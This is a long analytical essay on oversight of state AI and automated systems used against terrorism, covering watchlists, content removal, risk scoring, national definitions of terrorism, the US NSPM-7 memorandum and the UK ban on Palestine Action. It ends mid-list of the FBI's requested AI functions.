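# Oversight of AI used by states against terrorism without enabling repression

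## Three uses of AI against terrorism, and a test for oversight

Counter-terrorism agencies use artificial intelligence (AI), along with older automated data systems, for three main civilian tasks. They list suspected terrorists so that officials can recognise them, have terrorist material removed from the internet, and score people on their risk of turning to violence. Police forces, intelligence services and border agencies operate most of these systems, and online platforms operate others, sometimes on a government's orders. Armed forces also use AI to select targets, but the law of armed conflict applies there and the safeguards are different.

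The state user, meaning the agency or official who operates such a system, can also use it against people who have nothing to do with violence. States have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, and some define it to suit themselves. Ní Aoláin (2023), then the UN Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, found in *Human rights implications of the development, use and transfer of new technologies* that states with very poor human rights records had obtained high-risk technologies in the name of security and used them against dissent, journalism, legal representation and humanitarian work. Oversight means the arrangements that allow someone other than the state user to notice and stop such misuse.

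### What the systems do

A watchlist is a shared dataset of people a government knows or suspects to be terrorists, which officials use to screen travellers and others. The American list is unclassified but sensitive, and holds names, dates of birth, fingerprints, photographs and iris scans, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. Typically an intelligence or police officer proposes a name, other officials decide whether the evidence meets a written standard, and visa, airline and border systems then compare each applicant or passenger with the list. Humans decide whom to list, and older software compares the names, mostly using rules that allow for variant spellings. Machine learning is used mainly for face recognition and other biometric matching. Some new travel-screening systems contain no AI. Just Security's *Will the Next U.N.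 Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable* notes that goTravel, a program the UN gives member states for analysing airline passenger data, apparently has no AI functions so far, although the UN has indicated that the next generation may. A person who matches an entry can face a long search, questioning, a refused visa or a refusal to board, often with no explanation. The match may also be wrong. In March 2025 GAO made 24 recommendations to seven federal agencies about problems the list causes for individuals, including misidentification.

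Content removal works on files and posts. Much of it is hash matching, which finds copies of known files by comparing short digital fingerprints. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a database where member companies share these fingerprints, labelled by type of content and terrorist group, without user data. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, while a perceptual hash also finds files that look alike, such as a cropped video. Neither needs AI in the usual sense. Platforms also use AI classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to estimate whether new material is terrorist, and human moderators check some of what the classifiers flag. States can ask or order a platform to act. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, explains that under an EU regulation a national authority can send a removal order, which requires the platform to take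 the material down, or block it in every member state, within one hour. The person who posted it loses the post and perhaps the account. FRA also found that moderation by authorities and platforms can fall harder on Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny.

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to be, or become, a terrorist. Older scores come from a form that a psychologist or case officer fills in, or from a rule written by a person, such as one that flags certain travel routes. AI scores come from a statistical model that learns from past cases which combinations of traits went with terrorism, then applies those patterns to new people. Border agencies can use scores to pick travellers for questioning, and police and intelligence services can use them to rank leads. Just Security reports that companies already offer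 border software that generates risk profiles of travellers. A high score can lead to surveillance, an interview or refusal of entry, and the person seldom learns that the score exists. People are put on a watchlist because an official thought there was evidence about them individually, but a score can make a suspect of someone no official had considered. At a UN event in March 2026, the campaign group Privacy International warned that these assessments are unreliable and can wrongly flag people as threats.

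It is hard to establish from outside how far intelligence services have moved from the older methods to AI. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 and focused on Britain, draws on leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' public statements. It concludes that the agencies can "likely" use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The word "likely" is important because the group infers use partly from capability. The report also finds, without relying on that inference, that almost all of this happens in secret.

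### Why states want them

The case for watchlists starts with names that agencies failed to share before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The national commission on the attacks found that the CIA knew of two of the attackers by early 2000, but their names went onto a watchlist only in late August 2001, when both were already in the United States. The American government created its consolidated watchlist in response to the attacks. It is hard to argue that border officers should not have had those two names, and few critics of watchlists do.

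The argument for AI is about the volume of material that agencies must process. In *Maths and MI5*, McCallum (2023), the head of Britain's domestic security service, told an audience in Glasgow that MI5 now uses machine-learning models to turn as much audio as possible into searchable text. When he joined in the 1990s, hundreds of staff in headphones turned recordings into usable information. MI5 builds the models itself because commercial products often cannot cope with audio recorded in difficult conditions. The director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has similarly said that AI helps its staff translate foreign languages and "find needles in haystacks quicker than ever before" (quoted in SecurityWeek).

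There is also a serious privacy argument for the tools. McCallum gives the example of a prolific contributor to extreme right-wing forums. An investigator may need to know whether he also watches beheading videos, but doesn't need to see the sport he watches. Software that picks out violent images can intrude on the man less than a human viewer would. The agency must still obtain the whole data stream first, so the argument supports filtering better than it supports collection. McCallum also hopes for encryption methods that would let MI5 and, say, a travel company find the people who appear in both their records without either sharing the rest.

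A false positive is a person or item that a system wrongly flags as terrorist, and a false negative is a terrorist whom it misses. McCallum calls false positives bad and false negatives "even worse", and an agency that agrees will prefer a system that flags more readily. The threat makes that preference understandable. MI5 and the police have disrupted 19 late-stage attacks since the start of 2020, according to techUK's *MI5 Director General issues latest threat update*. But false positives mainly harm people outside the agency, who have no say in how readily the system should flag.

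The figure does not show how much AI contributed to those 19 disruptions. *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism* (UN Human Rights Council, 2026), the concept note for a UN side event, describes many of the systems as still in development, with unproven effects in real conditions, and warns that their proponents, including companies, may overstate the benefits. The evidence from the agencies is much better for transcription, translation and image search than for prediction. Those three uses help an analyst read material that somebody has already decided to examine, and their errors are comparatively easy to check against the original. McCallum, though enthusiastic about AI, says that there is too little terrorism, "thank heavens", to produce the large datasets that some statistical methods need, and that MI5 therefore relies hugely on human judgement.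 This shortage of data weakens the case for risk scores more than for any other use of AI against terrorism.

### Error, misuse and repression within the rules

People often object to these systems for different reasons, and a remedy for one problem may not help with another, so three failures need separate names. The examples are invented.

*Error* is flagging the wrong person. For example, a dentist flies home from a conference, and a border officer detains her for six hours because she has the same name and year of birth as a woman on the watchlist. Everyone involved followed the procedure and wanted the right result.

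*Misuse* is use that breaks the system's rules. For example, a police analyst who may use the system only for terrorism investigations searches it for his former wife's new partner. This is misuse even though the data are accurate and the search works correctly.

*Repression within the rules* occurs when officials follow rules that themselves target dissent. For example, a parliament might amend its terrorism law to cover "incitement to economic disruption". A week later, an officer could list the organiser of a rail strike under the amended law, with the correct name, a complete file and a superior's required signature.

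Better data and better models reduce error, but they do not stop the analyst, and they make things worse for the strike organiser, whom a more accurate system will find sooner. An error rate will not reveal the organiser's case, because the organiser is a terrorist under that country's law, and anyone who tests the system against the agency's own labels will count the listing as correct. Strict internal discipline can catch the analyst, but it will not reveal the organiser's case either, since it only ensures that the officer who made the listing followed the rules.

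The boundaries can blur because rules widen over time. In 2017 the UN Security Council, worried about fighters travelling to and from Iraq and Syria, required all states to develop systems for collecting biometric data. Ní Aoláin found that states have since used collection at borders to regulate migrants and obtain surveillance data. The resolution contained little about human rights limits, so a state could make that shift without obviously violating it. She describes the move from exceptional to general use as predictable, which suggests that a safeguard designed for a tool's first purpose will often not suit how the tool is used a few years later.

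### Four questions for any safeguard

A safeguard that works against error may be useless against a government that means to do harm. Four questions help to tell the difference:

1. Does the act leave a record the user cannot avoid?
2. Does someone outside the user's command see it?
3. Can that person stop or reverse it?
4. Does the measure still work when the government itself wants the abuse?

The usual record is a log of who searched or changed what, when and why, made as the act happens. It fails the first question if an official can borrow a colleague's account or ask a partner agency to run the search. A published inventory of the AI systems an agency uses meets a more basic need, because people cannot request the logs of a system they do not know exists.

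Audit access is the power of someone outside the user's command to inspect or test a system, its data and its logs. It lets that person see the record, but not stop the act, so an inspector who sees everything but can only write to the minister meets the second question of the test and not the third. There are two routes to stopping the act. The first is contestability, the flagged person's ability to learn of a decision, get reasons, answer them and have the decision corrected. Redress is the procedure for seeking that correction. The second is independent review, scrutiny by a body that the state user cannot appoint, dismiss, defund or silence.

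German removal orders show how the questions apply to a fairly open system. The federal police issued 245 orders in 2025, down from 482 the year before, according to *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) by the Bundesnetzagentur, the country's network regulator. Each order is a formal act that enters a public count. However, the regulator attributes the fall to the police getting more material removed through referrals, the requests they usually send before an order. The count therefore covers a shrinking part of what the police have taken down, and the police can partly avoid the formal record. On reversal, heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* reports that objections were made against six of the orders and that all six succeeded. This is little evidence about the other 239, to which nobody objected. The objections also went to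 the police, who had issued the orders. Platforms and users can seek an outside decision in court, a right that VUB's *Regulating online terrorist content* counts among the regulation's safeguards.

None of this tests the fourth question, because there is no sign that the German government wanted those six posts removed regardless of the law. A government that does want the abuse to happen can change the rules, replace the reviewer or declare the matter secret. Often it doesn't need to, because the law already contains a national-security exemption, a clause that excludes security uses from a general law on AI or data protection. Just Security points to such clauses in the EU's AI Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, and in the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. It also cites a survey of 14 African countries, seven of which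 had limited their data protection laws in this way. Foreign suppliers could in principle fill the gap by refusing to sell, and international bodies could do so by attaching conditions to their help. But the UN programme that distributes goTravel attaches no human rights monitoring of its own and relies on national systems of redress. A dissident stopped at an airport with the software's help would therefore have to complain to the government that wanted the dissident stopped.

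## How the definition of terrorism decides whom a system flags

No definition of terrorism binds every state, so whether a dissident stopped at an airport counts as a terrorist depends on the law of the country that stops them. Negotiations on a general UN convention against terrorism have gone on for more than 25 years. In *We must ensure human rights are mainstreamed throughout all counter-terrorism programming* (Baroni, 2026), Ben Saul, the UN Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, says he expects no great breakthrough soon.

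Part of the dispute is about armed struggle. *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* (Fuhrer, 2026) reports that at the UN Human Rights Council in March 2026, the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation wanted any definition to exclude people fighting an occupation, and Algeria recalled that its own liberation movement had once been labelled terrorist. Security Council resolutions oblige each state to write its own definition. States are already promoting counter-terrorism tools without a common definition. The ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, reports that the United States circulated a draft during talks on the UN's counter-terrorism strategy in June 2026. The draft cut references to privacy, surveillance and human rights, but kept, and in places expanded, the provisions on AI, biometrics and watchlists.

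### One arms factory, three definitions

Saul proposed a narrow model definition in a January 2026 report, and *Defining Terrorism to Respect and Protect Human Rights* (Tlhacoane, 2026) reproduces the text. It defines a terrorist offence as a serious criminal act that intentionally causes death, serious bodily injury or hostage-taking. The purpose must also be to provoke terror or to "unduly compel" a government or international organisation, the person must intend to advance a political or ideological cause, and the conduct must intentionally cause serious damage to a country or an international organisation. Protest, dissent and strikes fall outside the definition unless they intentionally kill or seriously injure. Fuhrer adds that Saul would count property damage only where it is a direct means of causing death or injury.

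British law is much broader. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, as summarised in the Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026), serious damage to property counts as terrorism if the person means to influence the government or intimidate a section of the public, and acts for a political, racial or ideological cause. The American federal definition of domestic terrorism lies between the two. It requires a crime dangerous to human life that appears intended to intimidate or coerce civilians, or to influence a government by similar means.

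Suppose activists break into a factory because it supplies weapons for a war they oppose. The table applies each definition to three versions of the break-in.

| What the activists do | Saul's model | UK Terrorism Act 2000 | US federal definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smash machines at night, with nobody inside | Not terrorism | Terrorism, if the damage is serious and they mean to influence the government or intimidate people | Probably not, because nothing they do endangers life |
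| Smash machines and throw smoke bombs near fleeing staff | Not terrorism, unless they mean to kill or seriously injure | Terrorism, on the same conditions | Possibly, if the smoke bombs endanger life and the apparent aim is to coerce |
| Deliberately inflict a grave injury on a guard | Only if the attack also does serious damage to the country, among other conditions | Terrorism, if they mean to influence the government or intimidate people | Possibly, if the apparent aim is to coerce |

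Prosecutors could charge the activists with ordinary crimes in all three versions, so the factory's owner does not depend on terrorism law for protection. The terrorism label matters more for people who never went near the factory. Once a group is labelled terrorist, its donors, members and sympathisers can become suspects too, and these are the people an analysis of bank transfers or phone contacts will find.

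The broader definition is defensible. Someone who disables a power grid or an air force's planes can coerce a government without hurting anyone, and Saul's model would leave some of these acts to ordinary criminal law. A government may also reasonably want to use its stronger powers before an escalating campaign kills someone. But broad wording gives a great deal of discretion to the official who applies it. Tlhacoane writes that governments in the Arab region rely on anti-terrorism laws to jail opponents, journalists and human rights advocates. The Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies' *Vague definitions of terrorism used to suppress peaceful opposition and undermine rights* (2026), a statement to the Human Rights Council, notes that for two decades successive UN rapporteurs have named vague definitions as one of the most common enablers of abuse.

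### How a repressive system can pass its audit

The definition enters a system before any software runs, through the written standard for a watchlist and the labelled examples from which classifiers and risk models learn. The invented strike organiser, whom an officer listed correctly under an amended law, is one instance of a general problem for anyone who hopes to prevent repression by checking such systems:

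1. An audit checks whether a system follows its rule.
2. The rule rests on the legal definition of terrorism.
3. The definition may cover dissent.
4. Where it does, a system that flags a dissident is following its rule.
5. A repressive system can therefore pass its audit.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and in some countries the definition clearly covers dissent. The first two premises are easier to dispute, because an auditor could be authorized to check more than the rule, and an agency's working rule may be looser or stricter than the statute it is based on.

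An inspector general who examined FBI investigations of political groups concluded that agents had broken no FBI or Justice Department policy in opening them. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, attributes this largely to permissive policies. When the groups had committed crimes, some of which were acts of civil disobedience, the conduct rarely amounted to terrorism. The inspector general was reviewing human decisions, but a reviewer who checked software that made the same decisions against the same policies would have had to pass it too.

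### The American memorandum of September 2025

On 25 September 2025 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which the White House published as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). The reasons he gave in it included the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, the killing of a healthcare executive in 2024, two attempts on Trump's life, and a shooting the day before he signed it that targeted an immigration enforcement facility in Dallas. He argued that organised networks were behind the violence and that the police should intervene before the next attack, which is a normal aim of counter-terrorism.

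The problem is how the memorandum describes the people to look for. It lists "common threads" behind the violence, among them anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity, "extremism on migration, race, and gender" and hostility to people with traditional views on family and religion. The Attorney General must prioritise politically motivated "terrorist acts such as" trespass, destruction of property and civil disorder, and identify the motives and behaviours common to the organisations behind them. Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which combine FBI agents with local police, must investigate funders and employees as well as attackers. The Treasury must guide banks on which transactions to report. The memorandum does not mention AI, but agencies could build a risk score from a list of beliefs and behaviours that supposedly precede violence.

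It is unclear how far this goes beyond the statute. The memorandum cites the federal definition when it invites the Attorney General to propose groups to designate as terrorist, and it requires officials to act within existing law. Read cautiously, it makes trespass a priority only when the trespass also meets that definition. But if it is read more loosely, terrorism investigators would also investigate the activists who smash machines in an empty factory, although those activists have probably committed no terrorism.

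Human Rights First's *Presidential Memo Purporting to Counter Domestic Terrorism and Political Violence* accepts that political violence is a proper government concern, but objects that the memorandum conflates it with protected protest, speech and association. The FBI generally answers such criticism by saying that it investigates violence and leaves speech and peaceful protest alone. Its rules forbid agents to open an investigation "solely" because of protected speech, as Defending Rights & Dissent's *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026), a critical briefing for Congress, acknowledges. The word "solely" matters because a file full of someone's opinions no longer rests solely on opinions once an agent adds one arrest for trespass.

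Most accounts of what officials have since done with the memorandum come from its critics. The Attorney General's instructions for carrying it out, issued on 4 December 2025, became public through a leak. Brzozowski (2025), in *The Bondi Memo's Quiet Rewriting of Domestic Terrorism Rules*, argued that they refocused counter-terrorism on "Antifa", a loose current of anti-fascist activism, and greatly weakened safeguards adopted after the surveillance scandals of the 1970s. By July 2026 the scholar Melinda Haas, in an article republished by Techdirt, had called NSPM-7 the legal engine of a wave of terrorism prosecutions against left-wing protesters. That month the administration hosted a meeting on left-wing terrorism for representatives of more than 65 countries, which matters because governments exchange the names of suspects.

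The best-known prosecution followed a protest and shooting at the Prairieland immigration detention centre in Texas. A federal trial of nine people ended in 2026 with convictions that included material support for terrorists. In *Enemies of the State*, a report for the campaign group Free Press, Jindia and Benavidez (2026) present the case as NSPM-7 put into practice, and object to a wider effort to use texts between friends and shared reading material as evidence of terrorism. The case is weaker evidence about NSPM-7 than they suggest, because the shooting took place in July 2025, before the memorandum existed, and a shooting for a political cause could be terrorism even under quite narrow definitions. It is harder to decide how much guilt extends to people who did not shoot.

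There is better evidence that the official categories are changing. Jindia and Benavidez report that in 2026 the government began classing opponents of data centres as "anti-technology extremists". ProPublica found that the administration's 2026 counter-terrorism strategy addressed left-wing extremism but omitted the far right. Yet Jindia and Benavidez cite reports by the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security showing that white supremacists have been the most lethal source of domestic terrorism since 2017, although attacks on right-wing figures rose in 2025. A system built around the new categories could therefore flag peaceful campaigners and miss some of the people most likely to kill.

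Officials can also apply the label without consulting the statute. After federal officers killed Alex Pretti, the Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, alleged that he had "committed an act of domestic terrorism". Her department said he was armed and had violently resisted. Just Security reports that Noem described "the definition" as ideologically motivated violence against a government. She left out the statute's requirement that the act endanger human life.

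### The British ban on Palestine Action

Palestine Action is close to a real version of the factory case. The group, founded in 2020, damages the property of companies it links to Israel's arms industry, especially Elbit Systems UK. The British government banned it as a terrorist organisation on 5 July 2025. Belonging to the group or inviting support for it now carries a prison sentence of up to 14 years, and displaying something that suggests support carries up to six months.

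Officials assessed three of the group's actions as terrorism, all because of serious damage to property. These took place at a Thales site in Glasgow in 2022, and at Instro Precision in Kent and Elbit in Bristol in 2024. The Home Secretary told Parliament that the Glasgow attack caused over £1 million of damage, including to submarine parts. Government analysts also assessed that activists in Bristol had used violence and weapons against guards and police. Counter-terrorism police argued that they could already prosecute individuals but could not dismantle a network of secret cells. The Home Secretary was also advised that there was no known precedent for banning a group over property damage. She confirmed the ban on 20 June 2025, hours after activists damaged two planes with paint at a military airbase.

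Huda Ammori, a co-founder of the group, challenged the decision in court. Nobody in the case disputed that Palestine Action was "concerned in terrorism" as the Act defines it. The definition includes serious property damage, which left little to dispute, so Ammori relied instead on her rights to free expression and assembly. In February 2026 the High Court found the ban disproportionate, reasoning that very few of the group's actions amounted to terrorism and that the ordinary criminal law could deal with those. It left the ban in force while the government appealed.

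Five judges of the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling on 15 June 2026. They described a covert organisation whose escalating attacks put people at real risk of injury. They accepted that the ban would deter some people from lawful support for the Palestinian cause, but gave more weight to the risk of future attacks. They also held that the Home Secretary, who had expert advice and answered to Parliament, deserved a wide margin of judgement. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) adds that the judges could identify no less intrusive measure that would have been effective. The legal commentator David Allen Green was more pessimistic, writing in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law* (2026) that an already broad law is now matched by broad ministerial powers.

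Ammori called the ban on Palestine Action "one of the most extreme attacks on free speech" in modern British history and planned to go to the Supreme Court and, if necessary, the European Court of Human Rights (AEJ UK, *Appeal court rules ban on Palestine Action is lawful*, 2026). By the time of the appeal ruling, more than 700 criminal cases connected to the group were pending in England and Wales. Police made dozens more arrests outside the court that day as demonstrators held up banners supporting the group (Shehadi, *Ban on 'violent' Palestine Action is lawful, UK Court of Appeal rules*, 2026).

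A post urging people to support Palestine Action was ordinary political speech on 4 July 2025 and possible evidence of a crime the next day, when the ban took effect. A company that had trained a classifier to find support for banned groups would have needed to relabel the post, and failing to flag it would then have counted as an error.

### What an auditor can hold a rule against

An auditor does not have to judge cases only by the agency's rule and can sometimes use the statute instead. In the United States, an auditor could compare case files with the federal definition of terrorism and identify people who had endangered nobody's life. Checking the same files only against a list of priorities that included trespass would miss them. The comparison with the statute works because American law is narrower than some of the instructions based on it. It would not work in Britain, where the statute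 itself includes property damage.

A British auditor would need human-rights law, particularly the proportionality test that both courts used. Under this test, a court asks whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure serves that aim, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to people's rights. This is an outside standard, and both courts rejected the government's attempt to escape it by arguing that support for Palestine Action fell outside free speech altogether. But the courts, ruling four months apart, reached opposite results on the same ban, partly because they disagreed about how much latitude to give the minister. An auditor can use the test to force a government to give reasons, but can't count on it to defeat the rule.

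The Home Secretary and the Court of Appeal agreed that people may still demonstrate for the Palestinian cause, and even against Elbit, without supporting the banned group. A system that flagged every such demonstrator would break that rule, and an ordinary audit could catch the error. The argument that a repressive system can pass its audit therefore applies much less to bystanders than to the people a broad law covers.

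The other reply is that an audit can do good even when it finds no violation, because the public may object to the rule once they can read what it permits. Publishing the text of NSPM-7 in the Federal Register did help its critics. Talking Points Memo's *Civil Liberties Groups From Across Political Spectrum Denounce Trump’s NSPM-7* (2026) reported their opposition by August 2026. But objections have not so far been enough to end the domestic use of counter-terrorism methods. On 1 December 2026, Yousef's *How the White House is targeting the left using a post-9/11 playbook* (2026) still reported growing evidence of it. The inspector general's earlier report on the FBI also had limited effect. The Brennan Center notes that terrorism task forces later investigated a Black Lives Matter protest and opponents of the Dakota Access oil pipeline.

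Published audits would probably help more if they contained findings that opponents could use in a court or a legislature. A finding of "no breach of policy" is of little use there. An auditor who must accept a broad definition of terrorism could still publish how many of the people flagged under it had killed, injured or endangered anyone, alongside the total flagged.

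## Watchlists: how names are added, matched and shared

In the United States, the legal definition of terrorism starts to matter to a person when an official proposes adding their name to the watchlist. Following an invented case through the system shows which decisions are made by people and which by software. Aleksandr Petrov is a delivery driver in Ohio and a lawful permanent resident. An FBI agent discovers that he has twice sent money to a man abroad whom the government suspects of raising funds for a terrorist group. Petrov may have known what the money was for, or he may have thought he was helping an old neighbour.

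### From suspicion to listing

Any federal law enforcement or intelligence agency can nominate someone, and the agent nominates Petrov. Because the suspected link is foreign, the nomination goes first to the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a classified database of identifying details and the evidence against each person. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* reports that the database held about 2.5 million identities in October 2020. Less than 1% belonged to U.S. persons, meaning citizens and lawful permanent residents like Petrov. Eligible names then go to the Threat Screening Center, which maintains the watchlist and makes the final decision on every nomination.

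A purely domestic case does not go through the first of these bodies. Only the FBI may investigate such cases and nominate people from them, and it also runs the Screening Center, which GAO calls the final arbiter. By GAO's account, nobody outside the FBI has to agree before an American activist is added to the list.

The main test is reasonable suspicion. Officials must know or reasonably suspect that Petrov has engaged in terrorism, is engaging in it or intends to. Helping someone else prepare an attack counts. Officials also need enough identifying information for a screener to recognise him. The test is easy to meet. Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* points out that a nominator need only think someone might meet the criteria, even if that person probably does not. The agent could nominate Petrov while believing he was most likely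 helping a neighbour. The article's authors had already criticised the list in a Brennan Center report.

A low threshold makes some sense for a list that exists to prevent attacks, because an official with enough evidence for a trial can usually arrest the suspect instead. The threshold is easier to defend when a listing leads to a bag search than when it leads to a ban on flying. It also depends on officials ignoring irrelevant facts about a person, and the rules on this are weak. Nominators may take race, ethnicity, religion or national origin into account as long as none of these is the "sole" justification. That word leaves the same gap as in the FBI's rule on protected speech. Petrov's religion could be the main reason for his nomination if the agent also mentioned the money.

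The Screening Center should reject any nomination that falls short of the criteria. An outsider could better judge how carefully it reviews nominations by reading the evidence behind a random sample of accepted ones than by counting rejections. If reviewers rejected one nomination in a hundred, the agencies might be sending only strong cases, or the reviewers might be approving nearly everything. A high rejection rate would be ambiguous too, since a reviewer can reject a file for lacking a date of birth without weighing the evidence.

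Removing a name from the list depends on someone reviewing it again. If the FBI investigates a domestic suspect and finds no link to terrorism, it should close the case and ask the Screening Center to remove the name. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog for counter-terrorism programmes, confirmed in January 2025 that the government prioritises new information over rechecking old information. The government has long said that it reviews the records of listed Americans every year. The board still recommended a "more proactive review" of those records and consistent methods for reviewing the rest, which suggests that it found the existing checks inadequate. Roughly a third of the listed Americans who filed complaints in 2022 and 2023 were removed from the list, though some removals may reflect new facts rather than an original mistake.

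### Five subsets with different consequences

The watchlist is divided into subsets, and a person's subset largely determines what happens to them. The table gives GAO's account of how the subsets apply to U.S. persons.

| Subset | Who goes in it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People who meet the reasonable-suspicion standard and also threaten terrorism against an aircraft, the US homeland or a US government facility abroad, or threaten a violent terrorist act that they are capable of committing | A ban on boarding any flight to, from or over the United States |
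| Selectee List | People who meet the standard and further criteria, which the government keeps secret | Enhanced airport screening, and perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the standard but not the Selectee criteria | The same as for the Selectee List |
| Other Known or Suspected Terrorists | People who meet the standard but not the No Fly or Selectee criteria | For permanent residents, possible refusal of citizenship or of entry to the country |
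| Exceptions | People who do not meet the standard but have a connection to a known or suspected terrorist | For citizens, possible loss of travel benefits such as low-risk airport screening; for permanent residents, extra immigration and security checks |

Petrov would probably be placed in the fourth subset, the default. He could keep driving his van for years and learn that something was wrong only when the government refused his citizenship application. To put him on the No Fly List, officials would need to find that he posed a threat of violence, and two money transfers are weak evidence of that.

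The exceptions are the hardest entries to square with the idea of a list of suspects. Petrov's wife could have an entry because of her marriage, although no official suspects her of anything. Such entries can be useful, since a visa officer may want to know that an applicant is close to a suspected bomber. The Screening Center sends them mainly to the immigration and visa authorities, and other agencies need approval to receive them. Still, a count of everyone in the dataset will include people the government does not suspect.

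Outsiders can't fully check whether officials have put someone in the right subset, because GAO had to leave out the Selectee criteria and some of the differences between the two Selectee lists. An airline passenger who gets enhanced screening on every trip may not be on the list, because random selection, an old conviction or an immigration violation can have similar effects.

### Where the name goes

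Once the Screening Center accepts Petrov's name, it sends the entry to other agencies. The State Department uses entries to make visa and passport decisions, the Transportation Security Administration to screen airline passengers, and the Defense Department to control access to military bases. Police officers see entries through the FBI's national crime database. The list also affects security clearances, credentials for transport workers and background checks on gun buyers. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2023), portions of the list go to more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, more than 500 private entities and around 60 foreign governments.

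Suppose Petrov drives through a stop sign and a police officer looks up his name. The officer's screen shows a possible match, with instructions to approach him with caution and call the Screening Center. The FBI also instructs officers not to tell people that they may be on the list. The government argues that a terrorist who learns he is listed could destroy evidence, change his habits or work out who informed on him. That concern is sensible when the person is a real conspirator. But Petrov's stop becomes tense and longer than usual, and because no one tells him about the list, he has no reason to mention the neighbour abroad.

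Several people have alleged that banks froze their accounts because of the watchlist, but they cannot easily show that the list was the cause because it has so many recipients and so little is disclosed.

### How matching finds the wrong person

A man's driver's licence may say Alexander, his airline ticket Alex, and his watchlist entry Aleksandr. Software that looked only for exact matches would not match either document to the watchlist entry. In *TSC Data Search Software Requirement* (2024), a notice to potential suppliers, the FBI explained that people also use nicknames and aliases, or change their names at milestones in their lives. It wanted name-matching software that could search up to 50 terabytes of data and find records an ordinary search would miss.

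Each rule that helps the software find Petrov under another spelling also matches other people. If it treats Alex and Aleksandr as the same name, it will flag every Alex Petrov who buys a ticket. Checking the date of birth reduces the false matches, but a birth date can contain a typing error, so a cautious agency may accept near matches there too. An Alex Petrov in Chicago, born a day later, could then be stopped by mistake. The agency has to decide how many people like him it will stop to avoid missing the driver from Ohio.

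The oversight board found that 40% of the people whom the system first flags as potential matches turn out not to be the person on the list. That is a share of the people flagged, not of the list's entries or of all travellers. The figure describes the first stage, before anyone has checked the match, and results partly from software designed to miss few people. But while the match is being checked, the man from Chicago may have to wait in an interview room, or by the side of a road with an officer who has just read a warning about terrorism.

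If the Screening Center tells the border agency that it has misidentified a traveller, the agency creates an override record so that its officers don't refer that person again for the same reason. The Transportation Security Administration keeps a Cleared List for airline passengers. These measures help people who resemble someone on the list, but they don't help an innocent traveller whose details an official has mistakenly copied into a terrorist's file, because those details do match the file.

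Better identifying information would reduce the number of mistaken matches. CBS News reported on a new standard under which officials would list a person only if they had enough identifying information, and would remove existing entries that lacked it. Officials were also giving priority to collecting facial images and fingerprints. The change probably helps the man from Chicago, but it means collecting more biometric data and perhaps dropping a dangerous person about whom little is known. It does not help the driver in Ohio, because his fingerprints would show that he is the Aleksandr Petrov on the list, but not whether he should be on it.

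Mistaken matches probably fall more often on people with Muslim names. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, analysed leaked watchlist data and found that the names were almost entirely "Muslim names". A traveller called Mohammed Ahmed is therefore more likely than one called Gareth Pugh to share a name with somebody on the list, even if every entry is sound. On its own, the finding is weak evidence of biased listing, because most people on the list are foreigners whom the government believes to have ties to jihadist organisations, and one would expect most of them to have such names.

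### What the oversight board did not examine

Most of what the public knows about the size of the list comes from the same board. Its latest count was more than one million people, including about 6,000 Americans. The Screening Center does not publish its own total, and GAO left the number of U.S. persons out of its public report because agencies considered it sensitive. The board will find it harder to repeat the count, since it had only one member left by April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

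Agencies also limited what the board could publish, and withheld details similar to some they had previously let it disclose. One example concerns "mitigating information", which probably means facts suggesting that a person is not a threat. For Petrov, it might be a letter in which the neighbour asked for help with a hospital bill. The board recommended that the government assess whether including such information makes the list more accurate. But readers of its public report cannot tell what counts as mitigating or how often anyone records it.

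The report's largest omission concerns speech and religion. People have complained for years that the watchlist falls disproportionately on Muslim travellers and on people engaged in activity protected by the First Amendment, including protest and journalism. Just Security notes that the board did not inquire into these complaints, so its report cannot show whether officials have listed Americans because of what they said or published. The overall figures cannot show this either, because a list of 6,000 Americans could consist entirely of dangerous people or include several hundred reporters and organisers.

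To find out whether a journalist was watchlisted for their reporting, an investigator would have to read the journalist's file and check what evidence remained without the articles, sources and travel to conflict zones. Reporters who cover armed groups meet members of those groups and keep their phone numbers. If an official treated those contacts as an association with terrorists, the rules would let the official add the reporter as an exception, without meeting the reasonable-suspicion standard.

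The board also avoided the more basic question of whether the watchlist makes anyone safer. An article in Just Security had recommended that the government set measures of the watchlist's usefulness. That would be difficult because officials can't count the attacks that the people they stop would have carried out, but they could record how often a match led to an arrest, a new investigation or nothing.

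### The FBI's request for predictive tools

So far, people have chosen the names on watchlists and have mostly used software to look for them. The FBI may want to change this. On 27 March 2026 it asked companies what AI products they could offer the Threat Screening Center. In the public text of the notice, *Threat Screening Center AI Enhancement* (2026), the bureau said it wanted to automate slow, repetitive tasks that involve large volumes of data, and to fill gaps in its records by querying outside systems.

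The contracting site Govly published a more detailed summary of the FBI request, which lists six functions. Five of them would help staff find and present information:

- a searchable store of procedures and directives
- a search across separate databases that cites its sources
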